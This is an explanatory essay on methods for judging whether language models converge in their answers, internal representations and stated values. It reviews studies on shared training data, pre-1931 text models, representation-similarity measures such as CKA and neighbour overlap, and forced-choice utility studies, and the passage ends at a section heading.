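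Wang and colleagues expect this mechanism to apply less directly to language models, which choose tokens one at a time at random and have no fixed starting noise. But random halves of a text collection also have nearly the same statistics, even when they share no documents. If 2% of 20,000 passages about time describe it as a river, the rates in two random halves will typically differ by about 0.2 percentage points, so two models trained on separate halves could learn the metaphor equally well.

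Agreement between models trained on separate samples is also weak evidence that they are right. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity about models that predict numbers. If D is the average squared difference between two models' predictions, E₁ and E₂ are their average squared errors, and E_avg is the error from averaging their predictions, then

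D = 2(E₁ + E₂ − 2E_avg).

Averaging cancels the errors that the models don't share. If each model has an error of 0.30 and averaging reduces it only to 0.29, then D is 0.04. If averaging doesn't reduce the error at all, the models must make identical predictions, however wrong they are.

A neural network can represent the average of two networks half its size. Eaton and colleagues use this fact to prove that two networks trained on separate samples must nearly agree if doubling their size would barely reduce their error. The proof assumes that each network is close to the best possible for its size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Still, it shows how two models can agree closely without sharing any training documents, even when both are inaccurate.

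### Different sources

Changing the source of the training data can change the statistics of the text as well as the documents, but only if the new source really is different. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) studied 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Some of the models trained on the Pile and others on OpenWebText. It tested how well three simple measures predict the probability a model gives to a word: how common the word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context.

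Early in training, the three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variation between words, depending on the model. That share later fell but stayed at about half or more even in the largest models. The models also went through the same phases on both collections, relying first on overall word frequency and later on longer sequences of words.

The agreement appears to survive a change of data, but only a small one. Word counts from the Pile predicted the OpenWebText models about as well as counts from OpenWebText did, and the reverse was also true. The two collections therefore have similar statistics, as expected, since half of OpenWebText's distinct documents are also in the Pile. The three measures also describe ordinary word prediction, so an odd answer that two assistants share could easily belong to the variation the measures don't explain.

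Comparisons between released models have the same weakness. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that models such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo cannot have completely independent training data. Like other research, it calls models "independently trained" if they have different designs and data pipelines, even when their data sources overlap.

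A more informative experiment would first measure the overlap between several data sources, then train models on the two that overlap least. Researchers can also vary the overlap in steps. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) does this by splitting a dataset into two that share a chosen amount of the examples in each class. If overlap causes agreement, agreement should rise with each increase in overlap. That pattern would be stronger evidence than a single difference between two pairs of models.

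### Different fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so researchers can repeat it many times with different data. Fortier and colleagues did this in their study of metaphors, and also measured how repetitive four models were after each stage of training. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts and calculated the average cosine similarity between answers from the same model.

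| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers have already converged after SFT and that later stages add only a little. This describes OLMo fairly well, but Tülu's scores after SFT are about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for pairs of answers with different ideas (0.70 to 0.72), and DPO then raised them by about 0.09. Preference training may matter more for some models than Fortier and colleagues conclude. The prompts that produced the most uniform answers after one stage usually did so after the next, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

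The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on SFT data to which they had added a single metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers. A single odd metaphor about food did not take hold. Repeated copies of the sandwich metaphor did, but the researchers tried repetition only for the topic of time.

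Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. The result with repeated copies limits that claim, and so does a second version of the experiment, which updated all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. The model again never used the food metaphors, but training on them reduced "photograph" from 79% to 32% of answers about nostalgia, and "river" from 57% to 39% of answers about time. If examples reliably change a model's answers even when it doesn't copy them, more varied SFT data could make models less repetitive, which the researchers doubt.

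The three base models produced varied images when given only the start of a sentence introducing a metaphor. With the assistant-style opening, their favourites for time ("river" for Llama 3.1, "thief" for OLMo 3 and Qwen3) made up 76% to 87% of answers. When the prompt included three familiar metaphors as examples, 82% of answers about time used "river". With three less conventional examples, only 27% did, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other images. The base models seem to have several preferences, and the prompt helps determine which one appears.

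OLMo 3 7B favoured "thief" before fine-tuning, but in the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print, it compares time to a river after SFT, DPO and RL. They print only one answer per stage, so this is weak evidence at most. If the pattern holds up, pretraining made each model likely to settle on one image, but later training made OLMo settle on the same image as Llama. The repetition within each model and the agreement between them would then have different causes.

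The fine-tuning experiments covered one base model and five topics, and used only about a thousand examples, whereas commercial developers may use millions. The one-word survey's results for OLMo also suggest that the preferences form in pretraining. Even if they do, their source will remain unknown until someone inspects or changes the pretraining data.

### Text from another period or language

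A few groups have replaced the pretraining data with text written before a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out that modern models are all related through the web, either directly or through distillation. They trained Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. For controlled comparison, they also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*).

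Talkie was trained on text from before 1931, when no language model had written anything. If the base versions of Talkie and its twin favour the same answer, neither a shared teacher model nor anything people wrote after 1930 can be the reason, unless newer text slipped into Talkie's data. A researcher could ask both to complete a metaphor about time. If both chose a river, they would have converged independently of modern text, but older shared documents could still explain the agreement. Isaac Watts's hymn of 1719, for example, compares time to "an ever-rolling stream", and the web has many copies of old hymns.

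Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the two training sets differ in more than their dates. Talkie's text comes from scans of printed pages, which software often misreads. The developers found that models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. The mix of subjects also differs. Talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Talkie might therefore disagree with its twin just because it is a weaker model. Adding similar scanning errors to the twin's training text would be one way to check.

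*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own study, which compared how talking to Talkie and to GPT-5.5 affected people's views of past morality. It notes that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date. GPT-5.5 matches Talkie much less closely than the twin does, so differences between GPT-5.5's answers and Talkie's can't isolate the effect of the period.

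Newer text can also leak in through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. Talkie, for example, can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested for leaks by measuring how well models predicted descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The paper's model, TypewriterLM, learned from English text published between 1700 and 1913. It and other historical models predicted descriptions of events after their cutoff dates less well than those of earlier events, while Llama 3.1 8B did about equally well throughout. A drop in average performance after the cutoff is reassuring, but it can't rule out a leak that affects a particular answer.

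Turning a historical model into an assistant can also expose it to a modern model's preferences. Talkie's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this process. If the assistant version of Talkie picked "serendipity" as its word, it might have acquired the preference from Claude.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting each training answer to common grammatical words and words from the old document it was based on. Even so, Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and a modern model helped select them. Base models are therefore safer for testing agreement.

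The results also depend on how the models are tested. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that models trained only on historical text represented the past best when scored on the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but did much worse than commercial models when they had to write freely. A comparison of metaphors should therefore measure the probability each model gives to "river", "thief" and a few other fixed options.

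Model families with a series of training cutoff dates could show when an agreement first appears. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several, including Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. If ChronoGPT's answers moved towards those of current assistants only in the versions from 2023 onwards, chatbot-written text would be a plausible cause, although human writing also changed over those years.

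Training models on different languages removes more of the shared wording. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff. An English and a Polish model would still share translations, including the Bible. A Classical Chinese model should share far fewer documents with either. If it also linked time with a river, though, it could have learned the comparison from Chinese writers who made it independently. In the *Analects*, Confucius stands by a river and remarks that things pass away like its water. The models would then have converged without a shared document, but their agreement would reflect people in different places having the same idea.

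### Different architectures, and changing two things at once

Michaelov and colleagues also trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models, which process text in different ways, on the same OpenWebText passages in the same order. They used six seeds of each architecture. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two models gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93, so this kind of agreement does not require a transformer.

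The models were small, with 130 to 169 million parameters, and were trained only briefly. Correlation can also miss differences between models. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that rank words by frequency would have a correlation near 1 even if one gave the common words higher probabilities than the other did. All three architectures were also trained to predict the next word, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that objective from the effect of the data.

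Changing only the architecture or only the data can mislead if their effects interact. A two-by-two design avoids this by comparing pairs of models that share both, only the architecture, only the data, or neither. Here are two invented sets of results, using an agreement score with a baseline of 0.20.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same data, different architecture | 0.74 | 0.50 |
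| Different data, same architecture | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Different data, different architecture | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Main effect of sharing data | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Main effect of sharing architecture | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Interaction | 0.02 | 0.26 |

The main effect of sharing data is the average of the two same-data scores minus the average of the two different-data scores. In result A, this is 0.77 − 0.48, or 0.29. The main effect of architecture, calculated the same way, is only 0.05, so data matters much more than architecture here. The interaction measures how much the effect of one depends on the other. Sharing an architecture adds 0.06 when the data is the same and 0.04 when it differs, so the interaction is 0.02 and the two effects roughly add.

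In result B, sharing only the data or only the architecture raises agreement by just 0.04 compared with sharing neither, but sharing both raises it by 0.34. This could happen if each architecture picks up different quirks of the same text. The main effects, 0.17 each, summarize this pattern poorly. A researcher who started with models that share both and changed only one factor would see agreement fall by 0.30, and might attribute nearly all of it to whichever factor they changed.

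In both results, models that share neither data nor architecture still score 0.46, well above the baseline of 0.20. This remaining agreement is convergence in the sense that it doesn't depend on sharing the particular data or architectures in the experiment. It could come from the facts, the training objective, or statistics that both datasets have in common.

The smallest version of this design needs eight models: two datasets, two architectures and two random seeds for each combination. Without the second seed, no two models would share both data and architecture. Eight models make 28 pairs, but each model appears in seven of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence, and one failed training run would affect a quarter of them.

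The choice of datasets matters more than the arithmetic. The face experiment by Wang and colleagues had a true two-by-two design, and the pictures were similar in every combination. The data had an effect only when the datasets had different statistics, so someone who looked only at the face results might conclude that training data hardly matters.

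## Judging claims that representations have converged

Models can agree in how they represent inputs as well as in their answers. A model's representation of an input is a list of numbers, like the embeddings used to compare answers. Inputs that the model treats as similar get similar lists.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the structure behind them.

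That structure is a record of which things occur together. In the idealised world of their proof, each event has exactly one picture and one description. A model that learns to tell which observations occur close together will then give two of them, a and b, a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

plus a constant. If dogs and leads appear together eight times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 8, whether the model learned from pictures or from text.

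Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model represented the same items as similar. The match was closer for better language models and for more detailed captions. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

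Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. These pressures could act on models whose training data has no documents in common. But Huh and colleagues also expect convergence because more models now train on internet-scale data, which is a shared input.

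"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" lists several limits to its argument. A picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and the proof fails when pictures and descriptions don't correspond one to one. Robotics had not shown the same convergence, and narrow systems might never do so. Researchers also tend to aim for human-like systems and to choose designs that suit the available hardware, so models could converge because of their makers' habits.

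### Two ways to compare representations

Researchers compare the relations between inputs in one model with those in the other. They can't compare the two models' lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the order of the numbers is arbitrary.

Mutual nearest neighbours, the main measure that Huh and colleagues used, finds the k most similar inputs to each input in both models. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours for input i, the score is

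the average over inputs of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Here is an invented example with five captioned pictures and k = 2.

| Picture | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, moon | 0.5 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, ball | 0.5 |
| Ball | moon, cat | cat, dog | 0.5 |
| Moon | ball, cat | wolf, dog | 0 |

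The vision model puts the moon near the ball because both are round, while the language model puts the moon near the wolf because the two appear together in stories. The score is 0.5, the average of the last column.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities between all the inputs, including distant ones. Let X and Y be tables with one row per input, holding the two models' representations after subtracting each column's average. Then

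CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two models' similarities match exactly, apart from an overall scale.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend toward alignment, even among models of the same kind. They then switched to a measure based on nearest neighbours, arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This is reasonable, but they chose their main measure after another had given a weaker result.

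### Why unrelated models can score well

The score of 0.5 in the example is what two unrelated models would get on average. If the neighbours match only by chance, the expected overlap among n inputs is k/(n − 1), which here is 2/4. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found is about 16 times the chance level.

CKA has a much larger problem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that its chance level grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width of the representation (how many numbers it contains). In the comparisons that Huh and colleagues made, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average for randomly paired inputs,

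√(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1),

where P_A and P_B are the models' effective numbers of dimensions, which are high when a representation varies about equally in many directions. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models with 10 effective dimensions each would average 0.01. With 500 each, they would average 0.49. Larger models could therefore appear to converge just by using more dimensions.

Searching over layers raises scores further. Researchers often compare the representation at every layer of one model with that at every layer of the other, then report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 1% chance of passing a threshold by luck, at least one would pass 76% of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar representations, so the comparisons aren't independent and the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

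Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the pictures, using the same shuffle for every layer, and repeat the whole search for the best match. After a few hundred shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if s is below τ. Suppose a pair of small models has a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, while a pair of large models has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. The corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.20, so the apparent rise with size becomes a slight fall.

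They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

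### Two replies

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap covers only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all inputs and uses distances. Either difference could explain why CKA's trend weakened.

To separate them, You et al. used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the shortest total length. They measured how many links two models' trees share, ignoring the links' lengths. After the shuffling correction, this overlap rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did, and all 204 pairs scored above chance.

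They then gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(L_A / L_B)| / t),

where L_A and L_B are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller t is stricter. At t = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts for 0.39. This setting cut the neighbour score to 39% of its unweighted value and the tree score to 35%. At t = 0.01, both fell to about 6%, and stricter settings also weakened the trend with model size. You and colleagues conclude that models agree on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

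Shi and colleagues replied to both groups in October, pointing out that a spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so tree overlap is mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1. The remaining shared links were more common than chance predicts, but no trend with model size was established.

They also argue that the shuffling correction can create Gröger and colleagues' result. If the threshold rises faster with model size than the raw score does, as in the invented example, the correction reverses the trend. For the first LLaMA models, it changed a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. Shi and colleagues also compared fixed layers (the middle or the last) instead of searching for the best match, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had. With these changes, corrected CKA still rose with language-model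 size. They regard global convergence as an open question.

A low CKA may also reflect the training objective more than what the models have learned. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, two standard objectives can lead models to rank all distances identically but space them in different proportions. For example, squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 in one model might be 1.26, 1.73 and 1.90 in the other. Every input would have the same neighbours in both models, but CKA would be below 1.

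Shuffling is still a sound way to test whether two models are related at all. To compare large models with small ones, it seems better to choose the layers in advance and use a measure whose chance level doesn't depend on model size, such as neighbour overlap or a version of CKA that averages zero under shuffling.

### What happens with more pictures

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may have little to do with it, because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched for neighbours among up to 15 million captioned pictures. The share of ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%.

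The overlap was stable when k stayed at 1% of the collection's size as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree on broad categories but not on details. For example, both models may put a car near other cars, but the vision model's closest matches could be cars seen from the same angle, while the language model's could be captions that name the same make. The earlier studies used a k of ten with 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that those studies tested only broad agreement, including the agreement that Gröger and colleagues called local.

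Shi and colleagues object that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a larger collection. That is true, but models can still agree under this finer comparison. In the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued in 55 language models. The newer models aligned less closely with vision models than the old trend predicted from their scores on reasoning tests. The trend partly held for scores on two tests closer to next-word prediction. More detailed captions improved alignment only up to about 100 to 250 words.

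### Untrained networks that score higher

In *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), Usama and Chang report a result that seems to undermine the idea of learned convergence. They compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison using untrained versions with random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained networks and 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture and that training makes models less similar.

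CKA's bias could account for some of this gap. 800 problems are few for representations that contain more than 1,000 numbers each. Training can change a representation's effective number of dimensions, even though the model's width stays the same. If the untrained networks had 400 effective dimensions each and the trained ones had 50, their chance levels would be 0.50 and 0.06. The two CKA scores can't be compared fairly without a shuffled baseline for each.

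The bias can't explain everything, because neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained networks (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435). The overlap expected by chance with k = 5 is only 0.006, so the untrained networks did arrange the problems in similar ways.

The untrained networks probably agree because they all received the same text. An untrained network combines the words of a problem in a random but consistent way, so problems that share many words will probably have similar representations in any such network. The problems also came from four benchmarks, each with its own format. If this is right, the agreement comes from the test questions as well as the architecture. Shuffling would not remove it, because the relation between the inputs is real.

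A second experiment is consistent with this explanation. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared Qwen2-0.5B with Google's FLAN-T5 using pairs of words and short concepts. CKA was again much higher for the untrained networks (about 0.81) than for the trained ones (about 0.01). But neighbour overlap was lower for the untrained networks (0.05 to 0.06) than for the trained ones (0.18 to 0.30). Unlike long problems, single words share little text that an untrained network could preserve.

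The extreme CKA scores could largely be what unrelated networks would get. The test used only 24 pairs of concepts. With so few inputs, unrelated networks can have a CKA near 1 if their representations vary in many directions, or near 0 if a few very large numbers dominate the representations. Cárdenas Piepereit found signs of such large numbers in the trained models.

Neither experiment shows that similarity between trained models is left over from before training. Two people might sort a pack of cards by colour and agree completely, then take a lesson, sort the cards by meaning and agree on 60%. Their agreement has fallen, but all of the remaining agreement could come from the lesson. An untrained control shows how much similarity a network can produce without learning, but subtracting that amount from the trained score doesn't isolate the effect of training.

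### Why shuffling can't identify the cause

Shuffling the captions destroys every relation between the two models' inputs, whatever produced it. A score above the shuffled baseline therefore shows that some relation exists but doesn't identify its source. A model and its exact copy would pass, as would a student model and its teacher, two models trained on the same encyclopedia, or two models that learned the same facts from unrelated sources. Passing is about equally likely under shared data and independent learning, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

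Some philosophical criticism of the hypothesis also concerns what alignment can show. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations. Shuffling can account for alignment due to chance, but it can't show what the representations are about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It argues that reality is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. A more modest claim is that models learn the same statistical structure, but they could also learn that structure from overlapping web pages.

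Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that the shared structure comes from models learning the same attributes for each object, such as "animal" or "round", but giving them different weights. This would explain why models agree on neighbours more than on distances. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words, which they attribute to noise from limited data. The noise appears to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise.

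This pattern shows that the amount of data probably matters, but it doesn't show whether the models must share that data, because separate samples of English contain the same common words.

### How much pictures and text help

If a vision model learned only from pictures, it and a language model can't have copied the same sentence. Comparing the two also avoids the problem with untrained language models, because a picture and its caption have no words in common.

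Some of the vision models that Huh and colleagues tested were CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with captions. These aligned more closely with language models than the other vision models did, and their alignment fell after further training to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories. This suggests that captions in the training data can raise the alignment score, although it was not a controlled experiment. CLIP is therefore a poor choice for testing independent convergence.

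A vision model trained without text may still learn from pictures that people selected using words. DINOv2, which Koepke and colleagues used for most of their tests, learns without captions or labels, but its developers chose web pictures that resembled those in existing collections. One of these was ImageNet, whose creators had found pictures by searching the web for category names. People also influence the training data by deciding what to photograph and publish.

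The agreement that survived in the larger collections was about broad categories, and this kind of selection could produce such agreement. Koepke and colleagues say it is "expected from overlapping internet data", though they didn't test that explanation. Dogs also look like other dogs no matter who takes the photographs, so we would expect the same result even without overlapping data.

Human selection seems to matter less for colour. Huh and colleagues built one representation of colours from how often they occur near each other in photographs, and others from language models. All of them roughly matched how people perceive colours. People chose the photographs, but they mostly didn't choose which shades occur side by side in a sky or on an animal's coat. But the language models were trained on text written by people who can see colours, so the text may carry human perception into the models.

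A stronger test would change both the training images and the training text. Researchers could train a vision model on footage from automatic cameras that nobody aimed at particular subjects, and compare it with Talkie, the language model trained on text from before 1931. If their agreement still exceeded the shuffled baseline, neither photographers' choices nor the modern web could easily explain it. People would still have to write the captions for the test pictures, so some human influence would remain.

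### What a convergence claim needs

Each kind of evidence removes a different explanation, so a high score on one can't make up for the lack of another.

| Evidence | What it makes unlikely | What could still explain the similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A score above the shuffled baseline, with the search over layers included | Chance, model width and the number of layers | Anything the models or their inputs share |
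| A higher corrected score than untrained versions get on the same inputs | Similarity that a network preserves without learning | Shared documents, teachers or facts |
| A similar score after training on separate sources | The documents that the sources don't share | Common statistics, the training objective or facts |
| An internal feature that affects both models' answers in the same way | Similarity in parts of the network that the models don't use | Any shared input that taught both models the same method |

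To judge whether shared data explain the models' agreement, it matters most that their training data come from separate sources. The studies by Huh, Gröger, You and Koepke and their colleagues all compared released models whose training data probably overlap. Experiments that retrain models on separate data can address this, but they need the same shuffled and untrained baselines.

The last row of the table requires changing the models' internal activity, because a representation can contain information the model doesn't use. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model's answer would be correct, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. They conclude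 that models share this information but hardly use it. However, the classifier's small advantage means they may not have found the right directions.

They also found that similar representations don't imply correct answers. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. The pattern was reversed for mathematics problems, where the average was 0.76 on hard ones and 0.89 on easy ones. These groups are smaller than the full set of 800 problems, which raises CKA's chance level, so the exact values are unreliable.

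Cárdenas Piepereit tested more directly whether one model can use another's representations, by training a small network to translate one model's activity into another's. For three pairs of models tested on 20 new questions, the translation was closest to the target model's own representation of the right question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activity halfway through the target model and had it generate text.

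With Qwen2-0.5B as the source and Phi-3-mini as the target, the new text matched the right question in seven of 30 trials. The text never matched the right question when the inserted activity came from an unrelated one (p = 0.047). It also never matched for the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the target, even though the translation step had worked about as well. The samples were small, but the results show that translating between two representations doesn't guarantee that the second model will use the result in the same way.

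A flexible translator can also hide differences, because it may learn to convert between two different arrangements. A stricter test would be to find a feature in each model separately, such as whether a sentence is about the past, and check whether strengthening it changes both models' answers in the same way. A model and its fine-tuned copy would probably pass this test too, so researchers would have to run it on models trained from scratch on separate sources to learn anything about shared data.

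## Judging claims that values have converged

Assistants from rival companies often give similar moral advice, and some researchers conclude that their values have converged. Anyone looking for the cause must first decide what counts as a model's values.

Researchers measure values in three ways. The simplest is to give a model a questionnaire designed for people, often one based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, security, power and tradition. Another is to make the model choose between outcomes or actions. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) does this with dilemmas that set one value against another. The third is to observe what a model does in a task that doesn't ask about values.

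Questionnaires are the hardest of the three measures to interpret. Models have probably seen the standard ones in training, as *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) points out, so two models may just be repeating the same expected answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) criticises survey studies for assuming that a model's answers don't depend on the survey's design, and that its views on a few issues predict its views on others. It's also unclear whether a trait such as "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person, which *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem of construct equivalence. Two models can therefore agree on one measure and disagree on another.

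### Choices that become more alike with scale

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from forced choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders, then gave every outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the model favours it. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the model chooses x over y with probability

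Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability, as in item response theory. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 79% of the time. A computer searches for the utilities that best fit all the choices.

The fit was better for larger models. They were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, such cycles occurred less than 1% of the time. The researchers then compared the utilities of every pair of models and found that similarity rose substantially with scale, across model families. They call this utility convergence.

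Some of that rise would occur even if the models' underlying preferences were no more alike. Random noise in two sets of measurements lowers the correlation between them, according to the formula

measured correlation = true correlation × √(R_A × R_B),

where R_A and R_B are the shares of variation in each set that are not noise. Suppose every pair of models has a true correlation of 0.80. If 40% of the variation in two small models' utilities is real, their measured correlation will be 0.32. If the figure is 95% for two large models, theirs will be 0.76. Since Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more consistently, we should expect some increase of this kind. Researchers could estimate R by fitting utilities to two halves of a model's answers separately and comparing the results.

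Mazeika and colleagues hypothesize that the models converge because their pretraining data overlap, as other researchers have suggested for representations. Testing this would require training models on separate data and measuring their utilities.

### Whether the choices reflect stable values

Utilities fitted to a fixed list may not predict choices about slightly different outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote three better and three worse versions of each of 100 original outcomes, then compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

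GPT-5.4 passed this test in only 41.3% of comparisons with reasoning turned off and 58.6% with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply increase with size. The test is strict because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, but a model that always chooses the same side passes without distinguishing the versions. The scores are far above what random choices would produce, but they suggest that two models could agree on the original 500 outcomes and disagree when the details change.

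In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these preferences affect a model's work. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

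Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. The models could do better work, since entries written with an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8%. The near-even result doesn't show that the models have no preferences, because a conscientious translator would also do equally good work whatever the sponsor planned to fund. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the models' conduct seems to follow that training more closely than it follows their stated choices.

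The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the forced-choice method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. One question is which of two countries the model trusts more to be a force for good. The dashboard presents every pair to each model in both orders and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A country rated 100 points above another is chosen over it about 64% of the time.

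The dashboard doesn't report how similar the models are, but its data is public, so anyone could calculate the correlation between two models' rankings. They would need to check how often each model refused to choose, because the dashboard drops refusals, which could hide a difference. They would also need a baseline from people who answered the same questions, because agreement on a view that most people share, such as trusting Norway more than North Korea, is almost no evidence about why two models agree.

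### Why a correlation near 1 can mislead

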